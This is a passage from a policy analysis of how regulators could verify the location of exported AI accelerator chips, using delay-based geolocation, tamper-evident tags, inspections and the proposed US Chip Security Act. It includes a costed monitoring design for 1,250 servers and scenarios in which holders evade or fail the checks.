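Authentication is less of a problem, since UHF tags that can prove they hold a secret key are already on sale. Brass and Aarne's objection still applies to a regulator with thousands of small sites to cover and few inspectors. Such a regulator would do better to start with checks on the chips.

But their preferred method, delay-based verification, needs a running chip, so it would have shown nothing about Megaspeed's boxes. The two methods cover different periods, so a verifier who can afford both has little reason to use only one.

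### How delay-based verification works

A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random challenge and measures how long the answer takes to arrive. The chip computes the answer with a secret key, as an authenticating tag does.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is 200 km multiplied by the one-way travel time in milliseconds. The landmark measures the round trip, which is twice as long:

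*d* ≤ 100 km × (*r* − *p*)

Here *d* is the distance, *r* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *p* is the shortest time in which the chip could compute its answer. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, and the verifier sets *p* to zero, the chip is at most 300 km away. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia but not in Shenzhen, because a round trip over fibre from Singapore to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. With a second landmark, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

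Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay, so a chip is usually much closer than the fibre limit of 100 km per millisecond of round trip. The verifier can get a better estimate from the speeds that ordinary internet traffic achieves, but this is less safe because the holder could lease dark fibre, which is unused cable that can carry private traffic on a more direct route. If ordinary traffic covers only 50 km per millisecond, for example, a 10-millisecond answer suggests a distance of 500 km, but a chip on dark fibre could be 1,000 km away. Radio and laser links through air or space are 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use 150 km per millisecond instead of 100.

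The 10 to 1,000 km error that IAPS gives is small enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but locations closer to a border are harder to verify. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need an answer within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

A holder can also delay answers on purpose. This can't make a chip seem closer, but an answer that takes 60 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 6,000 km. The verifier should treat such an answer as missing. Otherwise, a smuggler could claim that a chip in China is in Malaysia and has a poor connection. An attacker who takes over a landmark can falsify the times directly, so no decision should depend on a single landmark.

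Published cost estimates for a software scheme differ. IAPS estimates less than $1 million to set one up and maintain it for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same work, give under $1 million for developing the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The lower estimate may be for a smaller network. If the scheme covered a million accelerators, even $12.5 million a year would be only $12.50 per accelerator per year.

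### Recognising the chip without its key

As with tags, a holder who extracts a chip's key can defeat the distance check. Tee and Happel propose hardware fingerprints, which would remove the need for a stored key.

Suppose a fingerprint test confuses two chips of the same model once in 10,000 comparisons. If the holder claims a chip is number 4471 and the verifier compares it only with that entry, a substitute has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. If the verifier instead searches 10,000 entries to identify a chip, it will get one false match on average. Fingerprints are therefore better for checking a claimed identity than for identifying an unknown chip. The verifier would also have to tie the fingerprint and the delay measurement to the same chip. Otherwise the holder could use a nearby chip to answer the timed challenge and a distant one to supply the fingerprint.

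The weakest part of a tag reading on a server's case is the assumption that the registered accelerators are still inside, and a fingerprint would help check that. Inspectors could use it on the servers they open, as a second test in case somebody has copied the keys. Fingerprinting only works while the chip is running, so it can't replace a seal on a box.

### Returns, visits and video

Random return requests, which give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send chosen chips to an embassy, test the same assumption without sending an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to send a chip from somewhere else. They would lend the holder spare chips in the meantime and start with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Each embassy would need secure storage and staff trained to spot replicas and swapped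 serial numbers.

A cargo flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler might still get a chip back before the deadline. A battery-backed seal would help detect this. Its log should show one opening, after the request, but would also show an earlier one if the chip had been away.

Asking the holder to return chips also tests only a few of them. If 96 of a site's 10,000 accelerators are missing, 50 random requests have a 38% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. An inspector who opens 50 servers can test 400 accelerators. If the 96 came from 96 different servers, the inspector has a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. Returns make more sense where the verifier can't easily visit. In some newer systems, several processors share a board, so the holder would have to send the whole board.

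An on-site inspection can add more to a tag reading than any other check, because the inspector knows where the reader is and can look at both the seal and the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections highly effective but too expensive for routine use. They recommend asking for a rack map and the names of the company's representatives beforehand, then checking credentials on arrival. They would like accredited private auditors to do some of the work, but no such accreditation exists yet.

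In a video inspection, an auditor watches through fixed cameras or directs an employee who carries one. The auditor can ask to see a particular rack, or have the employee hold up a code, to show that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspection as only moderately effective, partly because software can now fake such video convincingly in real time. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who interferes with it appears on video. For tags, video is most useful for checking the binding. The auditor can watch an employee fit a new seal after a repair, then send the new tag a challenge and see which server it is on. Video is much weaker evidence of where the building is, since a holder could fit out a similar room elsewhere and falsify the camera's coordinates.

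### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. The estimate excludes spending by chipmakers and their customers.

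By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate's version already included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But House and Senate negotiators were still working on the final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that revised wordings were circulating. The measure could still be dropped from the final defence bill, as another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, was a year earlier, according to The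 Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Whether tags could satisfy the law depends on its final wording. An August 2025 draft (House Rules Committee, 2025) would require each covered chip product to have a security mechanism that "permits location verification" using technology that is "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. A June 2026 draft (House Rules Committee, 2026) instead calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Another amendment filed with the committee defines the mechanism broadly enough to include a "physical security mechanism", and gives on-site audits and ping-based checks as examples.

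Under that broad definition, a sealed tag that auditors read at regular intervals could plausibly qualify. A tag on a crate probably could not, because the requirement applies to the chip product and the tag stops tracking it once somebody unpacks the server. The June wording is more demanding. A tag reading is reliable evidence only if the reader, the binding and the registry are all sound, so a company would have to submit the whole arrangement to the Commerce Department for approval, not just the tag. Delay-based checks would be easier for the department to approve because they need no equipment in the customer's building.

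### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Earlier that month, it had reportedly required this only of companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025.

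An open-source program on each server collects data about the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software supports three generations of chips but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, a verifier would have to rely more on data from the holder's server. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would take effect or how auditors would check locations.

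Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the original, voluntary version of the software was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement removes that choice for some customers, but it doesn't affect a trading company that never intends to switch the servers on. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. Tags would be most useful to it during these checks, because inspectors could read seals on unopened boxes.

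### Objections from industry and China

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's description of the bill's security mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This criticism is fair for a national scheme of tags, since nobody seems to have published even a small trial on accelerators. It is less convincing for delay-based checks, because developers have already tested a basic version on H100 chips. The former congressman also fears that customers will turn to Chinese suppliers, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. That objection applies to burdensome controls in general, and a tag could reduce the burden slightly if it allowed a government to license a sale that it would otherwise refuse.

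Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking at scale is infeasible, that tracking functions inside chips would give attackers a new way in, and that honest companies would bear the cost while smugglers evaded the system. The security argument has less force against an external tag, which has no connection to the chip's circuits, but the tag's signals could still reveal how many servers a company has, and the registry would be worth stealing. The cost argument applies even more to tags than to software, because a smuggler can cut tags off. Tags can be worth the burden only if the verifier promptly investigates missing ones.

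Beijing objected to the legislation as a whole in July 2026, when senators put the three chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had already objected to chip tracking in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

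A declared passive tag might cause less suspicion, because the buyer can see it, test when it transmits and confirm that it isn't connected to the server. The hidden trackers of 2025 make assurances about tags harder to believe. A verifier that wants a buyer's cooperation should therefore declare every device it attaches, and accept that smugglers will know about them too.

### A costed design for 1,250 servers

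Suppose a company in Singapore buys 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, for about $350 million. The servers spend three months in a warehouse before installation, then run for five years.

At the factory, a technician fits each server with two tags while someone from the verifier watches. One is a passive UHF tag with its own secret key. The other is a battery-assisted seal with a loop that crosses the lid and whatever holds the accelerator boards in place. The seal erases its key if the loop opens. They record both tags in the registry, along with the serial numbers of the server and its accelerators. The packaging must not include metallised bags, which would block the tags' signals.

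For the journey, the verifier puts trackers in 250 of the 1,250 crates, chosen at random. The company knows that some crates have trackers but not which ones. Once the crates are in the warehouse, an inspector makes three unannounced visits, each time reading every tag and testing the contents of ten crates.

In the data hall, the chips respond to delay-based checks every hour. Sealed readers at four doors log any tagged server that leaves. An inspector comes every three months without notice, reads all the tags and opens 50 randomly chosen servers. After a repair, staff fit a new seal while an auditor directs them by video. If a server fails to respond to the delay-based checks for three days, somebody inspects it in person.

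The table assumes that labour costs $100 an hour and each inspection trip costs $3,000 in travel.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-assisted seals | 1,250 at $40 | $50,000 |
| Passive tags | 1,250 at $5 | $6,250 |
| Fitting and registration | Two people, 15 minutes per server | $62,500 |
| Trackers | 250 at $150, including data | $37,500 |
| Warehouse visits | Three, at 26 hours each | $16,800 |
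| Door readers | Four at $5,000, installed and sealed | $20,000 |
| Data hall inspections | 20, at 46 hours each | $152,000 |
| Seals after repairs | 150 a year at $90, including the auditor's time | $67,500 |
| Visits after alarms | 12 a year at $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Registry | $20,000 a year | $100,000 |
| Delay-based checks | $12.50 per accelerator a year | $625,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $1.2 million** |

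This comes to about $960 per server, or 0.34% of the purchase price. More than half is the site's share of the landmark network, using the upper estimate of the network's cost and spreading it over a million accelerators. With the lower estimate, the total would be about $700,000. The tags themselves account for less than 5%. The table leaves out the cost of developing a seal that combines all these functions, which a verifier might have to commission. For a single site, that could cost more than everything in the table, but the cost per server would be small if many sites used the same design.

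### Against a careless holder

A careless company keeps poor records but isn't trying to cheat. Suppose it moves 20 servers to another of its halls, in Johor, and forgets to tell anyone. The delay-based checks may miss the move, because Johor is only about 25 km away and the chips' answers take about as long as before. But the door readers log 20 departures, and the verifier calls the company the next day.

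Tags would also help with spare servers in a storeroom. These can't respond to a delay-based check, so without tags they would look the same as missing ones. If technicians open a server and don't file a repair record, its seal will show at the next inspection that it was opened.

This holder doesn't need all the precautions. The verifier would save about $270,000 by dropping the seals, the trackers and the video checks after repairs, and by inspecting once a year instead of four times. It would no longer know when someone had opened a server, but it would still notice most mistakes.

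### Against a determined holder

Suppose a determined holder wants to secretly send 12 servers, worth about $3.4 million, to Shenzhen. If he takes 12 crates at random, there is a 93% chance that at least one contains a tracker. But he will probably search the crates first, so the verifier shouldn't count on a tracker being in the shipment.

His best opportunity is in the warehouse, where inspectors can't yet run checks on the chips themselves. He could extract the keys from both tags on each of the 12 servers and put copies on dummies in the crates. At $50,000 a tag, the figure assumed earlier, this would cost him $1.2 million. An inspector who tests ten of the 1,250 crates has a 9% chance of finding a dummy, or 25% over three visits. Testing 100 crates each time would raise the chance to 63% per visit but take 50 hours instead of five.

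The deception becomes much harder once the servers are due to start running, because the dummies can't answer the delay-based checks. The real chips could answer from Shenzhen over a fast link, but even at the speed of light in air, their reply would arrive at least 17 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, far too late for a server supposedly in Singapore. To pass, the holder would also need the keys from all 96 accelerators. At $50,000 per key, they would cost $4.8 million, more than the servers are worth. But the price per key might fall with practice, and a government might pay it anyway.

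The holder could more cheaply claim that the 12 servers had broken down. The copied tags would still respond but the chips would not, so the verifier would know which 12 servers to inspect. The holder could also claim that installation was running late, so the export licence should set a date by which every server must be running and require an inspection of any still in boxes after that.

Even if the holder copies every key, inspectors who open 50 servers every three months would have an 86% chance of finding at least one of the 12 dummies within a year, provided a copied key can't fool their test. A reliable fingerprint would be valuable for that test. Until one exists, inspectors have to look at the boards and run a demanding computation on them, which a dummy couldn't complete in time.

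None of these checks would detect a holder that keeps the servers in Singapore and rents them to a customer in China, because every tag and chip would correctly report its location. According to Holland & Knight, the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide such customers with more than a set amount of computing power. Enforcing that rule means examining the holder's customers and contracts rather than its hardware.
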